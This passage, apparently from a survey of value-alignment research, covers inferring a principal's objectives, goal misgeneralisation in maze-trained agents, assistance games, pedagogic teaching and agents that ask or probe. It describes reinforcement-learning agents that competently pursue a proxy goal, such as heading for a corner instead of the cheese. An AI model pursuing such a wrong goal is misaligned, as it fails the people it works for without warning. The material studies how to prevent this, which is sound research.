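Weights are especially hard to separate when the things they apply to tend to occur together. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the weights of simulated principals in two settings. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (good practice, such as preparing equipment first) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible whatever the risk). In the other, drivers choose routes through 714 road segments adapted from a map of Shanghai, weighing sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (avoiding fast roads) and efficiency (short travel time).

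The method first learns a reward function for each value from thousands of comparisons between trajectories. It then uses a version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that best explain a principal's behaviour. For the firefighters, the inferred weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones.

For the drivers, the inferred weights led to the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties, but several of the weights were wrong. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between fuel use and travel time. In their simulation, driving on faster roads uses less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save fuel. More data would not have helped, because the algorithm already had each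 driver's complete policy, meaning what the driver would do on every road segment.

The correlation may not be the only reason for the difference. The simulated firefighters chose actions at random, with better actions more likely, while the drivers always took their best route. As with the mud penalty, the firefighters' occasional mistakes would have given the algorithm information about how strong their preferences were, which it couldn't get about the drivers.

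Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also checked whether the inferred weights ranked random pairs of trajectories correctly. The weights did so 95% of the time for the driver above and at least 97% of the time for every other driver. That is a good result on the existing road network, where time and fuel stay correlated. But if the city opened a fast road that used a lot of fuel, the driver above would take it, because they don't care about fuel. An agent with the inferred weights would reject it if each unit of time saved used more than about three extra units of fuel, on the study's scale and with comfort equal.

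### When training rewards two goals at once

Ambiguity can also arise in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent doesn't have to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour. The designer, who is the principal here, supplies rewards during training, and a neural network gradually learns to move in ways that earn them. If the cheese is always in the top left corner of the training mazes, going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward. An agent that has learned to go to the corner will then perform as well as one that has learned to go to the cheese, until the cheese is moved.

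When an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation*. The term dates from 2022, when Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using modified video games. In one, agents learned to find a yellow diamond in a maze. When they were then offered a choice between a red diamond and a yellow line, they tended to go for the line, although the researchers had intended the shape to be the goal.

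In those experiments, the intended goal and its substitute, or *proxy*, usually coincided throughout training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked what happens when a few training mazes separate them. They built three tasks on 13-by-13 grids with randomly placed walls:

- In *cheese in the corner*, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese. The proxy is reaching the top left corner.
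- In *cheese on a dish*, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy is reaching the dish. The episode ends when the mouse collects either one. The researchers repeated the dish's position six times in the network's input to make it easier to learn.
- In *keys and chests*, the mouse earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training mazes have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is nearly always sensible. The test mazes have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that collects every key wastes time.

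The experiments varied the share of training mazes that separated the two goals from zero to 10%, and also included training only on such mazes. The agents were then tested on 256 mazes that mostly separated the goals. With the standard method, which draws training mazes at random from a fixed mix, agents pursued the proxy goal in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of the training mazes separated the goals. In the dish task, 1% was enough to stop agents from pursuing the proxy. The agents that failed could still navigate. They did well on ordinary mazes, and in the test mazes they reached the corner, collected the dish or gathered too many keys.

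An agent can learn to head for the corner even in mazes where reaching the cheese clearly earns more reward, because training maximises the average reward only approximately. Suppose the best possible score in a maze is 1, and the two goals require different behaviour in 1% of the mazes. An agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of mazes that separate the goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

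### Training on the mazes where the agent does worst

One remedy is to train for the smallest worst-case regret instead of the highest average reward. An adversary, another part of the training program, looks for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent always goes to the corner, those are the mazes with the cheese somewhere else. The adversary keeps presenting them until always going to the corner no longer earns a high score. In theory, an agent trained this way comes within a small margin of the best score on any mix of the available mazes, including mixes not used in training.

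Like Amin and Singh's approach, the 2025 method relies on finding mazes where the candidate objectives lead to different behaviour. But Amin and Singh's agent needs to see how the principal behaves in each new maze, while the 2025 method needs a correct reward in each one. The 2025 method therefore helps when the designer has already written down the right objective and training has failed to convey it, but it can't discover an objective that nobody has specified.

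The practical versions were more robust than standard training in most cases. One stored high-regret mazes and trained on them repeatedly. Another also edited those mazes slightly to produce similar ones. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the mazes separated the goals. The editing version worked in all three tasks with as few as one separating maze in 100,000, provided it could calculate the best possible score exactly.

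Outside a small grid, a designer usually can't calculate that score. The researchers also tested a more realistic estimate, the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the maze. With this estimate, the editing version did worse than standard training on keys and chests. High scores are hard to reach by chance when chests are scarce, so the adversary underestimated how badly the agent was doing in those mazes, which were the ones that mattered. If there were no separating mazes, the method failed unless the edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese.

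When the researchers kept the walls fixed and tried the cheese in 122 positions, some agents that passed on average still failed at particular positions.

### Which goal does a trained agent learn?

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that when training leaves several goals open, the agent usually doesn't behave erratically once those goals require different actions. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8×8 mazes. Such an agent could have learned to seek crosses, red things, only red crosses, or any object at all, because each of these goals would have earned the full reward.

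The researchers trained twelve agents to reach one object each, from a set of twelve possible objects. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave another 96 agents. Each training stage lasted three million steps. A further 190 agents trained with distractors, which were extra objects that didn't affect the reward. To see what an agent had learned to pursue, the researchers put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, over 100 episodes for each pair. They tested 276 pairs, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach.

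The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers scored every object the way chess ratings score players, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in pairs left out of the fitting. Where the agent had a clear preference, the predictions were right for 89.7% of pairs, compared with about half for random guessing. Training did not require this consistency, since most of these choices involved objects the agent had never seen together.

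The agents' preferences depended partly on which features the network learned most easily. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the cross was the strongest feature. The agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. A designer who wanted the agent to seek red things but tested it only with red crosses could not have known that it was following the shape.

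Agents also kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as redness, the second stage strengthened the preference for it and left the new shape with much less influence than it would otherwise have had. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, using 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% of the clear cases, compared with 72% for a version that considered only the last training stage. Ignoring the order of the stages made almost no difference overall. All the agents used the same kind of network and learning algorithm, with one training run each, so particular shapes may not influence preferences as strongly, or as weakly, in other systems.

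### Keeping both candidates open

Suppose an agent explicitly assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two goals, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner", then watches a principal walk to the corner in a thousand mazes, always with cheese there. Both goals predict every step equally well, so each still has a probability of 0.5 after the last maze. When the cheese appears somewhere else, the agent can calculate that the goals require different routes and how much it would lose by choosing the wrong one, which gives it a reason to wait for more evidence or ask a question.

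A network trained by reward in the same mazes has no comparable number. It outputs moves, and training doesn't penalise it for dropping one of the two explanations. Which one it follows depends on what is easiest for it to learn and what it learned before. The agent then acts on the result as competently as if the designer had specified it, so there may be no warning before it does the wrong thing. None of these studies compares the two kinds of agent on the same mazes, so the contrast is based on how they work, not on measured performance.

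Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this advantage. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method returns a single set of weights, so an agent that uses only those weights also has no record of the alternatives. An agent with a full belief can recognise ambiguity only between goals on its list. If its designer never thought of "reach the corner", it will be certain that the goal is the cheese. Recognising an ambiguity also doesn't resolve it. In the dish task, picking up either object ends the episode, so an agent that gives each goal a probability of 0.5 can expect to be right only half the time unless it gets more evidence before it moves.

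## What changes when the principal knows the agent is learning?

In most of the studies so far, the principal behaves as if nobody were watching, but a principal often has some choice about how much to reveal. On the open grid with goals A and B, a principal heading for B can start by going east or north without lengthening the trip. With β = 1 and equal priors, the agent gives B a probability of 0.38 after a step east and 0.82 after a step north, so a principal who wants the agent's help has a good reason to go north. An agent that expects this can learn more from a step east, because a principal heading for B would probably have avoided it.

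### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from a Markov decision process and give the principal and the agent a set of actions each, so that the next state depends on what both of them do. The game also needs:

- a set of candidate objectives, where each objective θ fixes the reward for every combination of state and actions
- a prior probability for each starting state and objective
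- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At the start, the principal learns which objective θ applies, while the agent knows only the prior. Both players see the state at every step. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that gives the highest expected total reward. The principal teaches and the agent learns because a better-informed agent earns more reward for the pair, though the rules don't require either.

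The forerunner of this game is the *hidden-goal* model, which Fern, Natarajan and colleagues used for tasks such as finding a folder on a computer (*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, 2014). The person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant sees everything except the goal. The person follows a fixed policy, which gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. The policy need not be good, but it can't respond to what the assistant believes, so the person never chooses an action, such as going north, in order to inform the assistant.

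### Why the agent's belief is enough

When players have private information, each may have to reason about what the other has seen, what the other thinks they have seen, and so on. An assistance game avoids this because only θ is private and it never changes.

Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the principal a rule, such as "go east if the goal is A and north if it is B". The principal applies the rule to the true goal, and the coordinator learns about the goal from the principal's action. This turns the two-player game into a one-player problem with a hidden state, called a *partially observable Markov decision process*. In such a problem, the current visible state and the probabilities of the hidden part summarize everything from the past that is useful for choosing an action.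 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the visible state and the agent's belief, so the agent needn't remember how it arrived at that belief. The proof assumes that the players can agree on their rules before the principal learns θ, which a person and a machine can't normally do.

### Why the game is still hard to solve

With five possible actions and three candidate objectives, the coordinator has 5³ = 125 rules to choose from at each step. Ten candidate objectives would raise that to almost ten million, and the coordinator has to evaluate each rule alongside every action the agent could take.

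Fern and colleagues prove that solving even the hidden-goal model is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This holds even when each action has only one possible result. Their proof relies on a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the task is over. They also study a restricted version in which the person is competent, always accepts useful help and loses nothing when the help is useless. In this version, an assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal, and the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals.

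Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm that avoids listing the principal's rules. It plans backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it has already computed how the agent would respond to each action the principal might take. Since the principal knows θ, the algorithm can then calculate the principal's best action for each θ directly. They tested it on a cooking game in which the agent has to work out which recipe the principal wants. With two ingredients, the standard method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and six and a half minutes for three, and ran out of memory at four. The new method solved the game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. It also works for a principal who makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann rule.

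*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the game to a single exchange in which the principal acts, the agent responds and both receive a reward. The players repeat this exchange many times, and the principal's objective can change between rounds. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to play such games. Over time, the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit applies to the worst case, so particular games may be much easier. The agent also sees its reward after every round, which makes learning easier than in a game where only the principal's actions reveal the objective.

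### Why an expert isn't the best teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to show the value of teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the principal and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The principal first makes two items. The agent sees which ones, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

An expert who ignores the agent makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. Making one of each is worth 1 whatever θ is, so the expert has no reason to do it unless θ is exactly 0.5. An agent that expects an expert responds to two paperclips with 90 more, to two staples with 90 more, and to one of each with 50 of each. Adding up both players' items gives these totals:

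| Principal makes | Agent makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

Suppose θ is 0.49. The expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the total is 46.92. Making one of each gives up 0.02 at first but raises the total to 51, because the agent then makes a better choice. Making one of each is best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, so a principal who considers the agent's response does this across the whole range, while the expert does it only at a single value of θ.

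If the agent knows that the principal reasons this way, it can no longer infer from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5, only that θ is somewhere in the range. Its best response is still 50 of each, so in this game the principal's teaching works even if the agent expects an expert.

The same researchers tested teaching on their navigation grid. The agent first watched the principal, then acted alone. It used Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method to look for weights that would reproduce the features of the route it had seen. In one condition, the simulated principal was an expert who collected as much reward as possible. In the other, the principal calculated which features the agent would expect to see, on average, under the true objective, then chose a route that balanced its own reward against matching those features.

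On a map with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the agent learned where the best cells were but little else. The instructive principal visited both areas, and the agent estimated the rewards much more accurately. Over 500 random objectives, instructive demonstrations led to lower regret than expert ones, whether the map had three features or ten. They also did better on two other measures of the agent's inference, though the three measures agreed only weakly. The instructive demonstrations worked best when the agent assumed an intermediate level of rationality.

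These principals were programs that knew which algorithm the agent was using. The experiment therefore shows how much good teaching can help, but not whether people would teach this way.

### Expecting to be taught

The agent on the navigation grid benefited from the teaching without knowing it was being taught. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) consider an agent that does know. They call a principal *pedagogic* if it considers what the agent will learn from its actions when choosing them, and an agent *pragmatic* if it interprets the principal's actions with this in mind. A *literal* agent assumes that the principal is only carrying out the task.

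Their pedagogic principal still follows the Boltzmann rule, but the value of an action now includes its effect on the agent's belief and on what the agent does next. The agent uses the resulting action probabilities to update its belief with Bayes' rule. This is circular, because the principal's choice depends on how the agent will interpret it, and that interpretation depends on how the principal chooses. The researchers look for a way of choosing and a way of interpreting that are consistent with each other, and calculate them backwards from the last step of the game.

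In one example, the agent initially believes the principal wants salad, but the principal wants soup. On the second turn, the principal waits. A literal agent still fails to infer the right recipe. A pragmatic agent that sees the same action reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make this clear, so the principal probably wants soup.

With four possible recipes and an agent that initially thought them equally likely, the pair cooked the right one this often:

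| Principal's choices | Expert principal, literal agent | Pedagogic principal, pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little if the principal makes so many mistakes that they obscure the lesson. The comparison also changes both the principal and the agent at once, so it doesn't show how a pragmatic agent would do with a principal who wasn't teaching.

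There may also be several consistent combinations of strategies. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a principal who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The red button would naturally mean the red object, but the opposite code works equally well if both players use it. If each player expects a different code, the agent will always fetch the wrong object.

### How much one action can tell a literal agent

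Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate a limit on what a literal agent can learn from one action. Suppose *k* actions are optimal under the true goal, *m* actions are optimal under a rival, and every action in the first group is also in the second. A perfect planner who picks evenly among the best actions takes any given one with probability 1/*k* under the true goal and 1/*m* under the rival. If the agent's prior beliefs in the two goals are *b* and *b*′, then after seeing one of the shared actions, its belief in the true goal is

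*mb* / (*mb* + *kb*′)

This is always less than 1, and no assumption about how rational the principal is can remove the ceiling.

For goals A and B, a step east is the only optimal first move towards A, so *k* is 1. East and north are both optimal towards B, so *m* is 2. With two goals, *b*′ is 1 − *b*, and the ceiling on the belief in A is 2*b* / (1 + *b*). From an even prior, one step east can raise the belief to at most 2/3, the value for infinite β in the worked example. If the prior on A is below 1/3, the belief stays below 1/2. At a prior of 0.25, it reaches only 0.4, so the agent still assigns B a higher probability even though the principal has made the best possible move towards A.

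The ceiling doesn't matter much if the agent can wait, because each further step east doubles the odds again. A prior of 0.25 becomes 0.57 after two steps and 0.84 after four. The ceiling causes trouble when the agent has to act at once. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, two players are building a shape from four blocks and have already stacked two. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The principal wants the first shape and places a block at the side. If the agent's prior on that shape was below 1/3, it places the last block on top and completes the wrong one. The principal could not have prevented this, because placing the third block on top would also have made the wrong shape.

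A pragmatic agent can exceed the ceiling. A pedagogic principal who wanted the other shape would have put the third block on top, where only that shape needs one, and lost nothing by it. A block at the side therefore identifies the first shape. Similarly, a step east identifies A if a principal heading for B would reliably go north. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signalling actions and the principal loses nothing by using them. They also give a fast algorithm for checking whether a game meets these conditions. They start from what an expert would do, which gives both players the same natural signalling convention to build on.

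The result holds for a principal who never makes mistakes, and it can depend on tiny differences in value. The pedagogic principal chooses by predicting how a literal agent would respond. Suppose that, wherever the third block goes, on top or at the side, the agent is nearly certain of the second shape and nearly always acts on its belief. It will then respond correctly to a principal who wants that shape in either case, so the principal has almost no reason to put the block on top, and only an extremely precise one would do so reliably. The researchers test their method by calculating beliefs for the block game, not with human players.

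### Do people teach the way the model expects?

People change their behaviour when they know that someone is learning from it. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) gave about 60 people a grid with three possible goals. Half only had to reach the goal, and the others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one route was less ambiguous than the other. People who were showing the goal took the less ambiguous route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

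Another group of about 60 people saw a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or made them lose 2 points when they stepped on it, which gives eight possible reward functions. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing wandered over several safe colours and went back and forth between them. They revisited cells an average of 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 for those only doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, recovered the rewards more accurately from the showing routes than from the doing routes.

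That raises the question of whether an agent should expect teaching at all. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that, in any game where both players receive the same reward, the four possible pairs rank as follows, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic principal, pragmatic agent
2. pedagogic principal, literal agent
3. literal principal, literal agent
4. literal principal, pragmatic agent

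Here a literal principal is one who isn't teaching. The pragmatic agent is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic principal, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic principal with a literal agent. A pedagogic principal with a literal agent does at least as well as a literal principal with a literal agent. The literal agent is the best partner for a literal principal, so that pair does at least as well as a literal principal with a pragmatic agent. An agent that wrongly expects teaching therefore never does better than one that wrongly expects none.

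Goals A and B show what is at stake. Suppose the prior on A is 0.25 and the agent has to choose a goal after one step. A principal who isn't teaching sets off for B by going east half the time. The agent then chooses correctly this often:

| | Principal teaches | Principal doesn't teach |
|---|---|---|
| Literal agent | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic agent | 100% | 62.5% |

The literal agent chooses B whatever it sees. The pragmatic agent takes a step east to mean A, which is wrong when a principal heading for B has gone east without meaning to signal anything. In this case, the pragmatic agent does better than the literal one if more than a third of principals teach.

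Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of agent on the coloured-tile data. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic agent did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal agent did with people who were. It also did slightly worse than the literal agent with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic agent did better with simulated teachers who behaved exactly as the model predicted, so the problem was that real people didn't behave that way.

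Part of that difference arises because some people didn't teach the way the pedagogic model predicts. That model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of those asked to teach. When the researchers simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic agent's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal agent's hardly changed. The pragmatic agent was still more accurate, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

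A model that allowed for a mixture of teaching and ordinary behaviour predicted people's actions much better, but using it didn't improve the agent's guesses about the rewards. Milli and Dragan explain that good predictions don't guarantee good inferences. A model can become more accurate by predicting, say, that people often walk in circles, but if they do so equally often under every candidate objective, the agent learns nothing about which one they have. It can only infer the objective from differences in how probable an action is under each candidate.

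Malik and colleagues found that success in their cooking game similarly depended on whether the principal taught. With four recipes, agents trained to expect teaching made the right meal more than 90% of the time with a simulated pedagogic principal. With a principal who ignored the agent's uncertainty, they succeeded about 70% of the time if the principal made no mistakes and about 40% of the time if the principal made some.

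Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic agents have an advantage even if their model of the principal is inaccurate, because they respond more strongly to what the principal does, which gives the principal more control over the outcome. In the example with A and B, a principal who wants A can get it from the pragmatic agent by going east, but can't get it from the literal agent at all. This is a real benefit that average accuracy can hide. But it doesn't refute Milli and Dragan, because the same responsiveness causes the pragmatic agent's mistakes when a principal heading for B goes east. The extra control is useful only to people who know how the agent will interpret their actions, so the case for a pragmatic agent is strongest when the principal has learned this or can easily correct the agent afterwards.

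### From ten candidates to 10^400

Until recently, researchers had studied assistance games with only about ten candidate objectives. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied one with more than 10^400, set in a version of Minecraft. The agent has to help the principal build a house without seeing the principal's plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

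A neural network uses what has happened so far to estimate the probability of each kind of block in each cell of the finished house, because no agent could list 10^400 houses and give each a probability. The network also predicts the principal's next action, suggests actions for the agent and estimates how much reward will follow. The agent uses these predictions to simulate many possible continuations before it acts. This method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a network with search in a similar way, to a game in which the player can't see the goal.

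The agent trained with a fixed model of a person. Because this simulated principal doesn't work out how best to teach, the method is in this respect closer to Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model than to a full assistance game. To choose the model, the researchers recorded five people building houses, half the time alone and half the time with help from an experienced player. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted actions nearly as well and matched people's speed, so the researchers used it for the main comparisons.

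The researchers first compared learning algorithms, using a simulated principal that only imitated people. On houses not seen in training, AssistanceZero built about 27% of the house, and the principal needed 158 building actions instead of 200. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, gave no help, and its best variant built only 7%. PPO had to learn both what the goal was and how to help from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

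The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with agents trained similarly to current AI assistants, using the combined model as the principal. One agent learned to predict what a person would do next, as a code-completion tool does, and built 2% of the house. Another received further training to imitate the experienced helper and built 3%, while AssistanceZero built 26%. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many chatbots use, because they thought people would find it hard to judge single moves in this game.

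In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice attempt, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained agent, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained agent and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

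The task is easier than the number of candidates suggests, because real houses have floors, straight walls and roofs. The agent had trained on many houses, so it could infer much of the rest from a few blocks. It could also start on jobs such as digging the foundations before it knew much about the plan. Participants were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others itself.

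## How can the agent find out sooner by asking, proposing or probing?

A pedagogic principal volunteers information, but the agent can also seek it by asking a question, proposing a plan, offering a choice between two routes, or acting so that the principal's next move reveals more. Each of these takes time or effort, so the agent needs a way to decide when one is worthwhile.

### What an answer is worth

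The earlier agent gives a mud penalty of *w* = 2 a probability of 0.6 and *w* = 20 a probability of 0.4. Without further evidence, it takes the sixteen-step detour, because the muddy route would cost 12 if *w* is 2 but 66 if *w* is 20. If it could ask for *w* and get a true answer, it would cross the mud only when *w* is 2. Its expected cost would fall from 16 to 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 16 = 13.6. The saving of 2.4 is the *value of information*, and the agent should ask if the question costs less than that.

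If the detour takes only ten steps, it is the best route for both values of *w*, so the same question has no value, even though the answer would remove all the agent's uncertainty. Reducing uncertainty (*information gain*) is valuable only if it could change what the agent does.

Mistaken answers can also remove most of the value of asking. Suppose the detour takes sixteen steps again, and the principal gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Crossing the mud after a correct answer saves 4, but crossing it after a wrong one loses 50. The value of asking drops from 2.4 to 0.54 × 4 − 0.04 × 50 = 0.16.

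This calculation covers one question and one decision. Over a long task, the agent would have to consider every possible sequence of questions and answers, so practical methods use simpler measures of what is worth finding out.

### Moving the principal to a revealing place

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for *critical decision points*, which are states where different candidate goals call for different next actions. For each goal, they average the ways a person might pursue it into one set of action probabilities. They then measure how much the goals disagree in state *s*:

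*M*(*s*) = sum of *D*(*pᵢ*, *pⱼ*) over all pairs of goals *i* and *j*

Here *pᵢ* is the set of probabilities for the next action if the goal is *i*, and *D* is a distance between two such sets. One option is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A state counts as a critical decision point if *M* exceeds a chosen threshold.

On the open grid with goal A at (4,0) and goal B at (4,4), suppose the principal chooses evenly among the best steps toward its goal. At (0,5), the best steps are east and south for both goals, so *M* is 0 and the next step gives no information about which goal the principal has. At (0,0), the best step is east for A, and the best steps are east and north for B, so *M* is 0.5. At (4,2), the best step is south for A and north for B, so *M* is 1 and one step identifies the goal. Amin and Singh's agent created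 informative choices by rebuilding the maze, but this agent has to get the principal to an informative position on the existing map.

The agent plans several moves ahead, alternating between its own actions and the principal's likely responses. It scores each possible future for progress on the task and for how much the principal's next action would reveal. It takes the first step towards the best-scoring future, watches what the principal does, updates its belief and plans again.

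Ghose and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where an agent and a principal take turns preparing one of 30 meals and only the principal knows which. The agent makes progress by doing the early steps that many recipes share, which leaves the principal with the steps that set them apart. If the meal could be salad or stew, the agent finishes gathering the ingredients that both need. The principal then has to put the kale in either the bowl, for salad, or the pan, for stew.

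A meal takes 18.7 steps on average if nobody does anything unnecessary. The methods added this many:

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points | 0.70 |
| Information-gain planning | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian delegation | 11.0 |

Bayesian delegation updates a belief about the recipe from the principal's actions and helps with the most likely one, without trying to prompt actions that would reveal the recipe. It often committed to the wrong recipe early. The version that did not use earlier actions could fetch combinations of items that no recipe uses.

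The information-gain planner differs from the new method in two ways. It favours actions that should change the agent's belief the most, and it measures progress by the recipe that currently looks most likely. The gap between 0.70 and 7.02 therefore doesn't show that disagreement between goals is the better measure of information. Some of the gap probably comes from choosing steps that remain useful if the agent's guess is wrong. *M* also counts disagreement between two goals the agent has already ruled out as much as disagreement between the two most likely goals, which a good measure of information gain would not do.

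### Hide-and-seek on a grid

The navigation test is a game of hide-and-seek, so the agent, as the seeker, tries to thwart the person's goal. The hider follows one of six to eight strategies, each leading to a different hiding place, and the seeker has to work out which strategy it is from occasional glimpses. Both players see only what is in front of them. A hider who spots the seeker takes evasive action, which reveals little about where the hider was going.

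Ghose and colleagues divide the map into a square grid and find the cells where the strategies diverge. The seeker shows itself so that the hider escapes towards one of these cells, then moves out of sight. When the hider returns to the original route, the seeker can see which way they go.

On four simulated maps, this seeker caught a simulated hider sooner than one that explored at random or one that chased the hider whenever it could see them. Chasing kept making the hider evade, which made the seeker's guesses worse. In a demonstration with two small wheeled robots, a researcher steered the hider along set routes. The probing robot caught it in 27 time steps on average, 24 fewer than chasing and 39 fewer than random exploration. The benefit depends on the map, however. Ghose and colleagues note that watching is enough where strategies diverge in many places.

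### Proposing a plan

An agent can suggest what to do and learn from the principal's response, instead of arranging for the principal to act. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) built a game for *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* in which a human commander directs three simulated scouts across a map of 20 by 20 cells. The scouts have to find a safe path from one corner to the opposite one. On the way, they can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect gold. The commander is given a percentage weight for each of these aims. The scouts share one estimate of the weights, which starts at 25% for each aim.

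In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts can't keep proposing until the commander says yes, so they have to act on what they have learned. If the commander accepts a route towards a suspicious device, for example, the scouts raise their estimate of the weight on investigating devices. The scouts also reason pragmatically. They assume that the commander chose, from the eight possible combinations of answers to three proposals, the one that would bring their estimate closest to the true weights.

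Yuan and colleagues' scouts propose the best plan under their current estimate. If all three routes ignore the suspicious devices, a commander who cares about devices can see what is wrong and correct it. The scouts might learn faster by proposing the route they are least sure about, but Yuan and colleagues decided against this because repeated doubtful proposals would make the scouts look unreliable and hide what they currently believe.

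The experiment compared three groups of 45 students. One group saw only the proposals, another also saw a brief reason for each, such as how much time it would save, and the third saw a fuller account of what each route would gain and give up. The researchers measured how well the scouts ranked the four aims, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The correlation was 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones, which corresponds to putting roughly 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of aims in the right order.

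The scouts used the same learning method in every group, so the explanations must have helped by improving the commanders' answers. The difference appeared within the first quarter of the game. Compared with brief explanations, full ones gave people a more accurate idea of what the scouts believed but did not significantly improve the scouts' ranking. Yuan and colleagues suggest that accepting or rejecting three routes may be too coarse a response for people to use their extra understanding. They found no difference in how much people trusted the scouts.

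The researchers excluded 13 people from these figures as outliers. Because every group had pragmatic scouts, the experiment can't show whether expecting to be taught helped. The researchers also didn't test whether a better ranking of the aims led the scouts to do the task better.

### Choosing between two routes

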